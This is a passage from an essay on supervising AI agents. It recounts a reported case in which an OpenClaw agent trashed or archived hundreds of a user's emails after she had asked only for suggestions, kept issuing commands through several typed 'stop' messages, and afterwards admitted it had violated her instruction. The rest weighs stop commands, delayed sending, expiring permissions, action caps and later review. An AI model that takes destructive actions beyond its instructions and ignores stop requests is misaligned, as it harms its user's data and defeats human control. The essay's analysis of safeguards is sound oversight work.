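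Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the chat on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and shut the processes down there. The press coverage rests on her posts and screenshots, which are good evidence of what she typed and what the agent did next, but weaker evidence of why the agent did it.

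Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction when the conversation grew too long. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent reaches that limit, its software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. Her large inbox had apparently triggered this, and the words "don't action until I tell you to" were lost. She was not certain of the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but may have missed one.

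The agent's account differed from Yue's. In an exchange printed in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. A model can apologize like this without any record of its earlier processing, so the reply is no reason to reject her explanation.

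The agent also wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. If so, Yue could probably have recovered many of them, since mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while. The same failure with outgoing messages would have been worse.

Yue, who works on AI safety, noticed the problem quickly and understood enough to try to stop it, but her messages did not halt the agent and she had no other control within reach. She said she "got overconfident" after weeks of good results on a small test inbox, which also fits the research on complacency.

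She had asked only for suggestions, so an agent with permission to read the mail but not change it could have done the job. The mail service would have enforced that limit even after the agent lost her instruction.

### Stopping an agent by voice

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw already had a built-in response to a plain "stop", but she had typed longer phrases. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes for a test version that added new phrases to stop the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The timing suggests a reaction to her case but doesn't prove it. The phrase must still be the whole message, so "Stop, I need those for my taxes" would presumably reach the model as an ordinary message.

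This strictness prevents accidental stops, which are a greater danger in speech than in text. A driver may shout "stop" at a child in the back seat or at the car in front. But the two possible errors are very unequal. If an unnecessary stop costs 1 unit, because the driver has to say "carry on", and a missed one costs 50, the agent should stop whenever the chance that the driver meant it is above

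1 ÷ (1 + 50) = 2 per cent

The agent should therefore stop when it hears almost anything that sounds like a command to stop. An unnecessary stop does more harm shortly before a deadline, so the agent should immediately say what it has left undone, as in "Stopped. The hotel is still booked."

The stop command also has to work when the agent is malfunctioning. Ordinary software outside the model should recognise the word and cut off the agent's access to mail, calendar and payments, without waiting for the model to finish a step or confirm the command. If the agent runs on a remote computer and the phone has no signal, the driver's "stop" won't arrive. That computer could pause risky work whenever it loses contact with the phone, though a long tunnel would then delay the job.

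Stopping an agent cannot recall a message it has already sent, and stopping partway can leave a job half done. A driver who stops the agent after three of six notices creates a new problem, because some recipients have been notified and others have not. An agent can reduce this risk by preparing all six notices first and sending them together, so that a stop comes either before all of them or after.

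### Controls for an absent user

Being able to stop an agent doesn't help users who haven't noticed a problem, which includes most drivers and everyone who is asleep. These users need limits that take effect automatically. Some products already have such limits, but that doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

| Control | Where it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | Typed phrases in OpenClaw | One reported failure; apparently no road tests of a spoken version |
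| Delayed sending | Ordinary mail programs | Apparently untested for mail written by agents |
| Pause when no answer comes | OpenClaw's default; Chat SDK | Descriptions of the software, without measured results |
| Expiry of authority | Time limits on single requests, as at Cloudflare | Only a proposal for an agent's authority as a whole |
| Review afterwards | Any agent that keeps a record | Small studies at a desk, none with people who had been driving |

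Delayed sending holds a finished message for a set time so that the user can still withdraw it. Gmail allows up to 30 seconds, which helps people who immediately notice a typing error but is too short for a driver who won't look at the phone for forty minutes. A hold until the car is parked would suit messages that can wait. If the message goes out automatically when the hold ends, the delay is a veto window, and the user's silence is weak evidence of approval, as in any veto window.

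If an agent pauses when its user doesn't answer, things usually stay as they were, which is a good default unless a deadline is close. Feng proposes that an automated car should plan how long it can wait for its driver and what it will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. An agent could decide both when it accepts a job, while the user is still listening: "If I can't reach you by ten to six, I'll keep the room."

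Permissions that expire limit the damage an agent can do when nobody is paying attention. Many trains brake automatically if the driver stops responding to a regular signal, and an agent's standing permission could similarly lapse when the user has not been in touch for some hours. A time limit alone is too loose for a fast agent, which also needs a limit on its number of actions. An agent that wrongly sends a message every two minutes would send 20 during a 40-minute drive, but a limit of five messages would stop it after ten minutes. In Yue's case, a rule that the agent pause after every 20 deletions would have kept the loss to 20 emails, provided that separate software counted the deletions.

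Review afterwards is the one part of supervision that a driver can do with full attention. It is less reliable than it sounds, because people in the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues missed some mistakes even at a desk. It also takes time, so most users will check only some of the agent's work. Suppose an agent has taken 40 actions in a week, two of them wrong, and the user checks ten at random. The chance that these include at least one of the two mistakes is

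1 − (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) = 44 per cent

even if the user recognises every mistake on sight. Random checks can show over several weeks that an agent is unreliable, but they are a poor way to find one cancelled hotel. The record should instead start with the actions that could cost most and that the user can still reverse, in order of how soon that chance ends. A wrong meeting tomorrow morning belongs above a trashed email that the user can restore for another month.
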